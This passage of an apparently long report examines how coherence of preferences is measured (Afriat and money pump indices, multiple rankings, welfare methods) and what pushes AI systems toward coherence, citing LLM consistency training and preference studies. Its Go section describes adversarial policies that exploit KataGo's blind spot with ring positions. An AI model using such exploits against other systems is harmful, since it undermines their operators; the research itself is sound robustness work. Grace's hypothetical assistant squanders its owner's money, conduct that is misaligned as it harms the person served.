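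A score of 55% is also worse than it sounds, because the best ranking always matches at least half of the choices used to find it, however contradictory they are. If a ranking gets a comparison wrong, the reverse ranking gets it right, so one of the two must match at least half. Researchers also fit utility models to the choices of language models, and there too an average score can hide a domain that the utility model barely fits.

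### How much does a contradiction cost?

Some contradictions cost more money than others. To measure the difference we need prices, so suppose the program makes the same six choices, but prices change from one offer to the next and the item it passes up is always cheaper than the one it picks.

| Domain | Bought | Price | Passed up | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | Scanner | $100,000 | Extra nurse | $95,000 |
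| Medical spending | Extra nurse | $100,000 | Vaccines | $90,000 |
| Medical spending | Vaccines | $100,000 | Scanner | $85,000 |
| Office equipment | Laptop | $1,000 | Printer | $950 |
| Office equipment | Printer | $1,000 | Desk | $950 |
| Office equipment | Laptop | $1,000 | Desk | $900 |

Economists infer that a buyer likes a purchase at least as much as anything else the same money would have bought, and strictly more than anything cheaper. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids cycles of these preferences in which at least one is strict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function fits a finite set of purchases if and only if they satisfy GARP. The program's medical purchases violate GARP, so no utility function fits them.

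Afriat also proposed a way to measure how badly. His efficiency index asks how far we must shrink the buyer's budgets, all by the same proportion, before the contradictions disappear. Let e be the fraction of each budget that remains. We then count a purchase as preferred to an alternative only if

e × (amount spent) ≥ (cost of the alternative at the same prices).

The index is the highest value, up to 1, that e can approach from below without contradictions. With e just under 0.95, the first medical budget shrinks to slightly less than $95,000. The nurse is no longer affordable, so buying the scanner no longer shows a preference for it over the nurse, and the cycle breaks. The program's index is therefore 0.95.

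Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring the money that a trader could extract. By buying the scanner when the nurse was $5,000 cheaper, the program acts as if upgrading from the nurse to the scanner is worth at least $5,000. By the same reasoning, upgrading from vaccines to the nurse is worth at least $10,000, and from the scanner to vaccines at least $15,000. A trader who sold it all three upgrades would collect $30,000 and leave it with the item it started with. For a cycle of n purchases, where x₁ is the first purchase, p₁ the prices at the time, and so on, the money pump index is

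[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

The ratio is the trader's profit divided by what the buyer spent. For the medical cycle, this is $30,000 / $300,000, or 10%.

The two indices can give very different results. Suppose the nurse and the vaccines had cost $100,000 when the program passed them up, and the scanner had cost $10,000. Cutting the budgets by one dollar would break the cycle at either of the first two steps, so Afriat's index would be 1, the same as for a perfectly coherent buyer. But the program would still be paying $90,000 too much at the third step, and its money pump index would be 30%. The results differ because Afriat's index depends only on the step where the smallest budget cut would break the cycle, while the money pump index adds up the overspending at every step.

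### What shoppers do

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to food purchases by 494 households at four grocery stores in an American city from 1991 to 1993, grouped into 26 four-week periods. At least one GARP violation appeared in 396 of the households, but the violations were usually small. The index averaged about 6% of spending, or $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213.

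Even these small violations might not be real. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not every coupon a shopper could have used. When they assumed that prices were uncertain by about as much as coupons varied, they couldn't rule out that every household was coherent. The test rejected coherence for about 5% of the violations only after they cut the assumed uncertainty to a fifth of that level. They acknowledge that their test rejects coherence too rarely, so the data are compatible with both fully coherent and slightly incoherent shoppers.

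An agent without coherent preferences can also pass a consistency test. When Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among foods at random, only three or four households in 494 violated GARP. Satisfying GARP is therefore weak evidence that a utility function underlies the choices, unless prices vary in ways that would lead a shopper without one to violate GARP.

The article also considers a shopper who uses one utility function for some purchases and a different one for others. Even a tiny change in prices can make such a shopper violate GARP, and the more the two functions differ, the more money a trader can extract. If people had different tastes in summer and winter, comparing their purchases across those seasons should reveal larger violations. Echenique and colleagues tested this with ice cream. The index was lower between summer and winter (1.52%) than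 between winter and spring (2.16%), so they found no sign of seasonal preferences. They caution that ice cream may be cheaper in summer, which could hide a change in taste.

Calculating the index exactly is difficult because 26 periods allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of up to four purchases. In a 2013 comment on the article, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that finding the exact mean or median over all cycles is computationally hard. Kader samples cycles instead in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026). He puts the periods in a random order, closes every run of consecutive periods into a cycle, and adds a cycle for every remaining pair. For 26 periods this gives 25² = 625 cycles. Short cycles appear in more of these random orders than long ones, so he gives them less weight. He then repeats the process and averages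 the index over the cycles that violate GARP.

Kader proves that the estimate converges to the exact mean as the number of random orders grows. For the same 396 households, the estimate is 6.07%, compared with 6.10% from the short cycles alone. Ignoring longer cycles therefore made almost no difference to the original result, although it might in a longer record.

### Consistency in a laboratory and wealth outside it

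People who are consistent in one domain might also be consistent in others. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) looked for evidence of this in *Who Is (More) Rational?* by comparing people's consistency scores in a single experiment with their household wealth.

The 2013 working-paper version reports an online experiment in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 decisions. In each decision, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out one of them with equal probability. The exchange rate between the accounts varied across decisions. Afriat's index averaged 0.881, which means that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions in a participant's choices. Participants with higher incomes and more education scored better, and older participants scored worse.

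Choi and colleagues then looked at the person who managed each household's finances. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18% more wealth among households with similar incomes, education and family structure. The figure ranged from 15% to 19% across their analyses. It hardly changed when they controlled for a household's income in earlier years, which suggests that the score wasn't just a proxy for past earnings. They conclude that the experiment captures an ability "that applies across domains".

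This is reasonable evidence that people who are consistent in one task tend to do better elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that they are consistent elsewhere, because wealth isn't a measure of consistency. A careful saver may, for example, have cyclic preferences about holidays without losing money. To find out whether people who are consistent in one domain are also consistent in others, researchers would have to score the same people in several domains.

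Consistency scores can also be unstable. In the experiment described in *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, people's Afriat scores on one set of choices had essentially no correlation with their scores on another (r = −0.033), and the same was true of the money pump index (r = 0.023). One likely reason is that Afriat's index depends only on the worst violation, so a single mistake can determine it. Random variation of this kind usually weakens a correlation rather than creating one, so it doesn't explain the link with wealth, but it does make a single score an unreliable measure of any one person's consistency.

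*A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* credits Houtman and Maks with another index, the size of the largest set of choices that a utility function can fit. For the purchasing program, the index is five out of six, because removing any one medical purchase breaks the cycle. In the memory experiment, this index was somewhat more stable (r = 0.303) but still not very reliable.

A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. Someone who put every point into the first account would get a perfect score, because their choices fit a utility function that counts only that account. But both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so choosing the second account whenever it was cheaper would have given that person the same chance of a larger prize. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each decision with the accounts swapped and recalculated the scores. The average fell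 from 0.881 to 0.733.

### More than one ranking

A shopper whose tastes differ between summer and winter has two utility functions, each consistent on its own. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) count how many preference rankings are needed to explain an agent's choices; a coherent agent needs only one. A set of rankings explains the choices if, for every menu, the option the agent chooses is the best available on at least one of the rankings.

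In one example, a diner orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices, but two rankings and a simple rule do: the diner uses one ranking when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they aren't. The behaviour isn't foolish, because a restaurant that serves frog's legs may also know how to cook a steak.

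It also takes two rankings to explain the purchasing program's three medical choices. "Scanner, nurse, vaccines" explains two of the choices, and "vaccines, scanner, nurse" explains the third. Both rankings can include the office items in the same order, so two rankings are enough to explain all six choices.

If there are N options, N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices. To see why, let b be an option the agent doesn't choose when every option is available. For each other option, make a ranking with that option first and b second. If the agent chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If the agent chooses b, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with the missing option first has b as its best available choice.

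This explanation works after the fact for any agent, much as a utility function over whole histories fits any behaviour. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero. So when there are many options, arbitrary choices would almost never produce a low count, and finding one is evidence of a pattern. A count near the maximum might mean that the choices have no pattern, or that they follow a simple rule of a different kind. For example, a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale follows a simple rule, but with 10,000 candidates, this voter's choices would need more than 9,400 rankings.

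The count of rankings also doesn't show how many domains contain contradictions. Suppose an agent has ten domains, never has to choose between them, and has a cycle of three options in each. Two rankings are still enough, because each can include the options from all ten domains. In general, the count for separate domains together equals the highest count for any one of them.

For this report, it matters more whether a simple rule determines when each ranking applies. The program with two prices for a day of illness needs one ranking for medical spending and another for workplace safety, and the department's name determines which one it uses. This is a clear case of between-domain incoherence. The purchasing program needs two rankings within one department, and the only way to specify when each applies is to list the offers. Kalai and colleagues admit that counting rankings is crude partly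 because it ignores this difference.

In some later models, several utility functions jointly influence every decision, like the members of Wentworth's committee, rather than applying one at a time. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* finds that, under certain assumptions, such models generally need at most five utility functions, or "reasons", for each "mistake". A few utility functions are therefore enough for an agent with few contradictions, though the number needed may grow large if there are many.

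### Keeping what nobody contradicts

A government that wants to act on people's preferences has to do so before economists have explained all the contradictions in people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose using only the comparisons that people's choices never contradict. Roughly, x is unambiguously better than y for someone if they never choose y when x is available.

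The purchasing program has never chosen the nurse when it could have had the scanner, the vaccines when it could have had the nurse, or the scanner when it could have had the vaccines. On this evidence alone, the whole cycle remains. But suppose the overseers offer all three at once and the program takes the scanner. Vaccines were also available, so they are no longer unambiguously better than the scanner. The other two comparisons still hold, and they don't form a cycle.

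Bernheim and Rangel prove, under weak assumptions, that their relation "unambiguously worse than" never contains a cycle. If each of three options were unambiguously worse than one of the others, the agent could never choose any of them from a menu of all three, yet it has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other standard distinguishes between more options without sometimes overruling what people choose.

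The method can also extract useful information from incoherence between domains. The program with two prices paid $200 to prevent a day of illness in one domain and refused to pay $60 in the other. If we treat a day of illness as the same outcome in both, its choices conflict at every price from $60 to $200. But it also accepted an offer at $40 and declined one at $300, and none of its other choices conflict with these. We can conclude that it values preventing a day of illness at more than $40 and less than $300, which is enough to settle some decisions.

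Bernheim and Rangel's approach, as Bernheim later explained, defines welfare directly in terms of choice rather than well-being or underlying objectives. It therefore can't determine whether $50 or $250 is the mistaken price. It may also support too few welfare judgments to be useful. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, which measures how precise the approach's guidance is on laboratory and field data, points out that an approach's other merits hardly matter if it offers little guidance about welfare.

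### When can domains be treated separately?

All these methods can be applied to one domain at a time, but this makes sense only if what happens in one domain doesn't change the ranking in another. Economists call this condition separability. If x stands for medical purchases and y for office purchases, the employer's utility is separable when we can write it as

U(x, y) = F(f(x), g(y)),

where F rises whenever f or g rises. The function f ranks medical purchases, and the ranking is the same whatever the office buys.

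Suppose each department has a fixed budget. If the medical department finds purchases with a higher f for the same money, switching to them raises U whatever the office department has bought. The same is true of the office department and g. Each department can therefore choose the best purchases within its budget without knowing anything about the other, and the employer loses nothing by letting them work separately.

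Separability doesn't guarantee that the budgets are the right size. The health ministry's total of lives saved is separable, but the ministry still saved fewer lives than it could have because it divided its money badly. Whoever sets the budgets needs to know F, but neither department does.

Risk can make separability fail even when every outcome is a sum of money. Narrow bracketing can therefore leave most agents worse off, though not those with constant absolute risk aversion who face independent risks.

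Goods that work together also break separability. Suppose the office can buy either a workstation that displays medical scans or an ordinary desk:

| Office purchase | Value of a scanner | Value of an extra nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 9 | 6 |
| Desk | 2 | 6 |

An employer with these values will buy a scanner in years when it has the workstation and hire a nurse in years when it doesn't. An auditor who saw only the medical accounts would think these choices contradict each other, but a single utility function fits both sets of accounts. Choices that seem incoherent within one domain may therefore be coherent when we also consider a second domain.

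Echenique and colleagues faced this problem because they had data only on their shoppers' food purchases. They had to assume that other spending affects food purchases only through the money left over, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they were testing this assumption and rationality together. A household that bought more coffee after getting a coffee machine might have failed the test even if its preferences were consistent.

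### Searching for one bad domain

An auditor who doesn't know that the program's problem is in medical spending might begin with its whole record. The table gives each measure for the two domains separately, for all six purchases, and for a longer record with 994 more office purchases that fit the same ranking of laptop, printer and desk. The last row assumes that the program has also chosen once from all three items in each domain, taking the scanner and the laptop.

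| Measure | Medical | Office | All six | Longer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases the best single ranking predicts | 67% | 100% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Afriat's index | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average money pump index of the cycles | 10% | No cycles | 10% | 10% |
| Rankings needed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Comparisons that survive | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The share of correct predictions is the easiest measure to misread because it is the only one that improves as coherent purchases accumulate. An auditor who calculated it for each domain would know to look at medical spending. To tell a stable cycle from random choice, the auditor would still need to repeat the offers and check the odds around each loop.

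Adding coherent purchases to the record doesn't change the next three measures. An auditor could use them to detect a problem, but not to find its location or extent. If the travel department had a cycle with an Afriat index of 0.90, the overall index would be 0.90 with or without the medical cycle. The money pump index has a different weakness. It averages over cycles, so many cheap contradictions in one domain can make an expensive one in another look mild.

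Bernheim and Rangel's method shows the auditor which options are left unranked, but not why. The scanner and the vaccines would be unranked if the program's preferences formed a cycle, but also if they had a gap and the program chose one on some days and the other on others. A gap need not cost the program anything if it remembers what it has turned down, while the cycle costs it $30,000 each time someone sells it the three upgrades.

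If a program puts a different price on a day of illness in each of two departments, it would still pass consistency checks run within each department. The auditor therefore also has to convert both departments' results to the same unit and test the combined record.

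## What pushes a learning system towards coherence, and where is the push weak?

Grace argued in 2021 that coherence arguments don't rule out any behaviour but do make some behaviour more likely, because a system that wastes what it wants gives somebody a reason to change it. If an auditor finds a cycle in a program's medical purchases and decides to wait, this pressure gives some reason to expect that a capable system will fix a fault that costs it money, but it doesn't guarantee a fix.

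Grace's example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the assistant likes agreeing with salespeople, but Grace replies that this may be false. If the assistant acts on a preference for gyms and a preference for money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is losing something it wants, even though some other utility function fits its choices. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea and will probably drive off eventually.

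### Who would remove the contradiction?

Grace gives three ways an agent could be pushed towards coherence: the agent can reform itself, its designers or its training can select for coherence, or coherent agents can outcompete incoherent ones. Any of these can fail to make the agent's values coherent in a particular domain.

According to AI Impacts, an agent can reform itself only if it can detect the contradiction, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, responds to the loss by becoming coherent, and can change its own preferences. In medical spending alone, the purchasing program could fail the first condition if it keeps no record of what it turned down, or the second if it buys a scanner only once a decade. Omohundro assumes that his self-improving machine meets the last condition, but a program that can't alter its own settings fails it in every domain.

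Self-reform is also less likely to remove a conflict between domains. Grace imagines a creature that will pay fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays but only ten on other days. If it really cares what day it is, it has no internal conflict to resolve. But suppose its owner, who doesn't care about the day, refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the creature then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they would have done better to buy the $13 ball, so the owner has a reason to change the creature, but has to compare the two decisions to discover this.

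Training can make a system more coherent even if nobody compares its decisions. The essay *Agency and Coherence* imagines a population of simple replicators with random reflexes. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first, so they end up where they started. Others avoid such cycles, reach favourable situations more often and leave more copies. The essay quotes Yudkowsky making a similar point about losing trades like those that lost Alice three apples. Each time training corrects such a loss, the system's separate habits become a little more consistent with one another. But training can correct only losses that occur during training and affect the score. If the program never meets the full circle of medical offers during training, or if nobody scores its medical purchases, the cycle can persist.

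*Agency and Coherence*, which its author labels as speculation, also contrasts training alone with training among rivals. In a lifeless environment, an incoherent agent falls into traps only by chance. Coherent rivals look for traps that let them take the agent's resources. Most machine-learning models train alone, so the pressure on them should be gentler, according to the essay, though it might still add up over a long enough training run. Even rivals have no reason to look for contradictions they can't profit from, as in Bales's example of the rare mineral.

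Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices between Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Human evolution may be a poor guide to machines, though, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer.

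### What coherence costs

One reason a contradiction can survive is that avoiding it takes time. A comment on *Agency and Coherence* compares a coherent agent that needs 1 unit of time per step with a careless one that needs 0.99 units but takes an incoherent step 1% of the time. If a single incoherent step loses the race, the careless agent wins an n-step race with probability 0.99ⁿ, which makes it the favourite in races of up to 68 steps. The calculation no longer holds once coherent rivals exploit the careless agent's mistakes.

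The burden can be far greater than 1% when many judgements have to fit together. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies how hard it is to check whether a set of probabilities is coherent. In a weather version of its opening example, a forecaster gives a probability of 80% to rain, 30% to the match being cancelled, and 60% to the statement "either it stays dry or the match is cancelled". The probability that it rains and the match goes ahead must be at least 80% − 30% = 50%. The quoted statement is false exactly when that happens, so its probability can't exceed 50%, which contradicts the forecaster's 60%.

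Three statements are easy to check by hand, but n basic claims can be true or false in 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a billion for 30 claims. Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is NP-complete even when each statement involves at most two basic claims.

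Their proof turns the puzzle of colouring a map with three colours, so that no two neighbours match, into a question about probabilities. For each country, say France, we give "France is red", "France is blue" and "France is green" a probability of 1/3 each. We then treat it as certain that no country has two colours and that no neighbours share one. If the map has a legal colouring, rotating the colours gives three legal colourings in which each country takes each colour once, and giving each colouring a probability of 1/3 produces exactly these figures. If the map has no legal colouring, the figures are incoherent. A fast way to check coherence would therefore be a fast way to tell whether a map has a legal colouring, which is an NP-complete problem.

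A computer can check small groups of claims for consistency, since even a thousand claims contain only about 166 million groups of three. But every small group can be consistent while the whole set is not. Suppose five people sit round a table and each votes yes or no, and a forecaster is certain that every pair of neighbours will vote opposite ways. Any three of these five predictions can be true together, but all five can't, because an odd number of votes can't alternate all the way round the table.

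These results concern beliefs. Finding a cycle in a list of preferences is much easier, since the time it takes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list. But the list can be enormous. A buyer who can choose any combination of 30 items has more than a billion combinations to rank. An agent that maximises expected utility also needs coherent probabilities, so the time needed to make coherent choices includes the time needed to check beliefs. A system with limited time can check small groups of choices that often come up together, but is more likely to miss a contradiction that runs through several domains.

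### A standard for reasoners with limited time

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a less demanding standard than full coherence for beliefs about logic and mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires too much here. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), points out that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that a reasoner doesn't can make a guaranteed profit from that reasoner.

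Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner will buy or sell it at the current price. Roughly, a trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader can exploit it using a strategy that a computer can work out efficiently.

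Suppose the price of one share swings between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, and its profits would have no limit. So a reasoner that meets the standard must eventually settle on a price. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the prices it settles on are coherent, but its earlier prices needn't be. The standard allows any contradiction that traders can exploit for only a limited total profit, even if it lasts a thousand years. It also assumes that traders can trade on every statement. In a domain where nobody trades, this argument doesn't show that the reasoner's prices will become coherent.

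Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that meets the standard and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and it doesn't make decisions, so it has no preferences to test. A similar standard for preferences would allow the purchasing program a preference cycle that costs it $30,000 once, but not one that a trader could exploit every year forever.

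### Two authors and one predictor

Language models first learn to predict text, and rewarding them for accurate predictions can itself produce contradictions. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint without peer review, gives a simple example.

Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. Anna always asserts a claim, and Ben always denies it. Anna writes formally 80% of the time, and Ben does so 20% of the time. When the text is formal, a perfect predictor gives the claim an 80% probability, because Anna wrote 80% of the formal text. When the text is casual, the predictor gives the claim a 20% probability. The probabilities of the claim and its denial add up to 100% in both styles, so the predictor is coherent within each.

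But someone could buy a share in the claim for 20 cents in the casual style and sell it for 80 cents in the formal style, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. In general, if Anna writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and Ben with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the guaranteed profit is ρ dollars. More text of the same kind or a larger model wouldn't help, because the predictor is already perfect and training scores each prediction in its own context, without comparing the two.

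One objection, which Dragonevskiy partly accepts, is that the predictor isn't making a mistake, because style is evidence about who is writing. The predictor's two answers conflict only if people use it for advice on whether the claim is true and treat the question as the same when its style changes.

Values can enter a predictor in the same way. If medical authors write as though preventing a day of illness were worth $250, and safety authors write as though it were worth $50, a perfect predictor will reproduce both prices and so be incoherent between domains. Further training could remove the conflict, but only if it compares the domains.

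### Adding a trader to the training

Dragonevskiy tested four small language models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. He asked each model for the probabilities of related statements and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee, per unit staked, by betting at those probabilities. Within a single question format, the highest median profit for any model was 0.024. He had committed to abandoning the project if every model's median was below 0.05.

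He continued because he found contradictions between formats when he looked at the data again. When he compared answers to Russian yes-or-no questions with answers to English true-or-false questions, the average profit ranged from 0.021 to 0.151, depending on the model. He hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the original test.

The contradictions were also much worse on some topics than on others. The table gives the median profit, out of a possible 0.5, from bets on statements and their negations or paraphrases.

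| Topic | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Who is older | 0.075 | 0.000 |
| Which mountain is higher | 0.249 | 0.428 |
| Which river is longer | 0.081 | 0.482 |

The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and ages and almost as incoherent as possible about mountains and rivers. Dragonevskiy attributes the incoherence to relations the model doesn't know for sure. The model also gave extreme probabilities to nearly everything. If a system is always certain, its answers will be either perfectly consistent or completely contradictory, so the zeros in the table don't necessarily mean that the model weighed the evidence well.

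Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model in two ways. One version learned only to answer factual questions. The other was also penalized by the amount an ideal trader would profit from betting on contradictions between a statement and its negation and between the two formats. In half of the first runs, the penalty backfired because the model avoided it by giving everything a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. He added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on known facts and ran each version ten times.

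| Measure | Before training | Facts only | Facts, trader and accuracy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Average profit from chains such as "A is older than B, B is older than C" | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new factual questions | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but no more coherent. Adding the trader greatly reduced the contradictions it could bet on, as well as contradictions in chains of comparisons, which it couldn't bet on. When Dragonevskiy removed the trader but kept the accuracy penalty, the profit between formats was 0.137, so the improvement between formats came from the trader. Much of the improvement on negations came from the accuracy penalty, which by itself reduced the profit on negations to 0.118.

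The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, where it cut the profit between formats from 0.125 to 0.061. It was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter model, where one run in four collapsed. All the statements came from templates, and the only record that he set his targets in advance is dated files he kept himself. Still, the experiments fit the idea that training alone leaves contradictions that a rival can remove.

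Reducing one kind of contradiction doesn't always reduce others. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, told GPT-4, now an old model, to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. The share of serious contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. This was mild pressure, because it changed only the model's instructions and not its training.

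### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

This pressure ought to work best in board games, because every game has a clear result and an opponent trying to exploit mistakes. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and they capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human.

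Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring while KataGo failed to defend it. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

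More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. That much search can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

KataGo's developers began to repair the fault in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker lost all 50 games against one repaired version, but began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two repairs of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table includes the May 2023 result from Wang and colleagues.

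| Program | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring practice, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used variations on a ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but programs that had learned to stop one still lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed the attacks on KataGo among the imperfections of programs trained this way.

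Since changing the type of network didn't remove the fault, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots. It may never build the ring, or never take advantage when its opponent neglects one, so even millions of training games put almost no pressure on it to play such positions well. Competition can remove a fault only if the opponent is able to find it.

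### Two evaluations of one chess position

Fluri and colleagues looked for contradictions in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, without needing to know the best moves. The engine rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Some changes to a position shouldn't affect this number. For example, if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who should win. The table shows how often the engine's evaluation changed by more than a given amount.

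| Change to the position | Positions tested | Changed by more than 0.05 | Changed by more than 0.25 | Changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

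Large contradictions were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that reduced its own estimate to 0%. Giving the engine eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a program that searched for bad cases, and it found up to nine times as many of the largest failures as random testing did. Stockfish, another superhuman engine that searches differently, also showed every kind of contradiction they tested for.

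### Bad judgement or contradictory values?

These faults are in how the programs evaluate positions, and don't show that their values are incoherent. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it lost the ring. We would expect this from a program that always prefers winning to losing but misjudges who is ahead. Leela's numbers are also forecasts of the result, so its two evaluations of one position are contradictory beliefs. The Go results do form a cycle, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, but this can happen without any player having cyclic preferences.

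In a game, the natural outcomes are winning, drawing and losing, and a single utility function over those fits both programs' aims. If we instead took arrangements of pieces as the outcomes, an engine that reversed its preference between two arrangements when we rotated both boards would have incoherent preferences.

The game results are more useful as evidence of how strong the pressure towards coherence is. KataGo had frequent feedback, high stakes in every game and an opponent as strong as itself, yet its training still left a fault that a human expert could exploit. Training gets less feedback about values, because there is often no final score to show that a choice was wrong. It could therefore leave contradictions in a system's values too, but results from Go and chess programs can't show how often it does.

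We can distinguish bad judgement from contradictory values by correcting the system's beliefs. If we gave KataGo accurate evaluations of ring positions, it would presumably defend its rings. The purchasing program might keep its medical cycle even if it had exact predictions of what each purchase would do for patients.

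## Do language models have coherent preferences, and in which domains?

Researchers can look for contradictions in a language model's values, rather than in its forecasts, by telling it the outcomes and asking which it prefers. Yiting Chen and colleagues did something similar in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), where they gave a GPT model budgets to divide in the domains of risk, time, sharing with other people, and food. Its choices were largely consistent with utility maximisation in each domain. However, testing each domain alone can't show whether the model's preferences are consistent across domains, and small budget problems cover little of what a model might have preferences about.

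### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote about 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and also asked it with the two options swapped.

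Five hundred outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked the language model about only some of them. They started with random pairs, estimated how much the model valued each outcome, and then asked mainly about outcomes that seemed close in value and that they had rarely compared. They made these estimates with a version of Thurstone's model that gives each outcome its own average value and spread.

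They then checked how well these estimates predicted choices they hadn't used for fitting. Prediction accuracy rose steadily with model size across the 23 language models they tested. Larger models were also more decisive, and the values they gave to gambles came closer to the expected utility of the prizes.

Mazeika and colleagues estimated the chance that a model's choices among three randomly picked outcomes would form a cycle. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. For the largest models, the chance was below 1%. The researchers conclude that language models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense".

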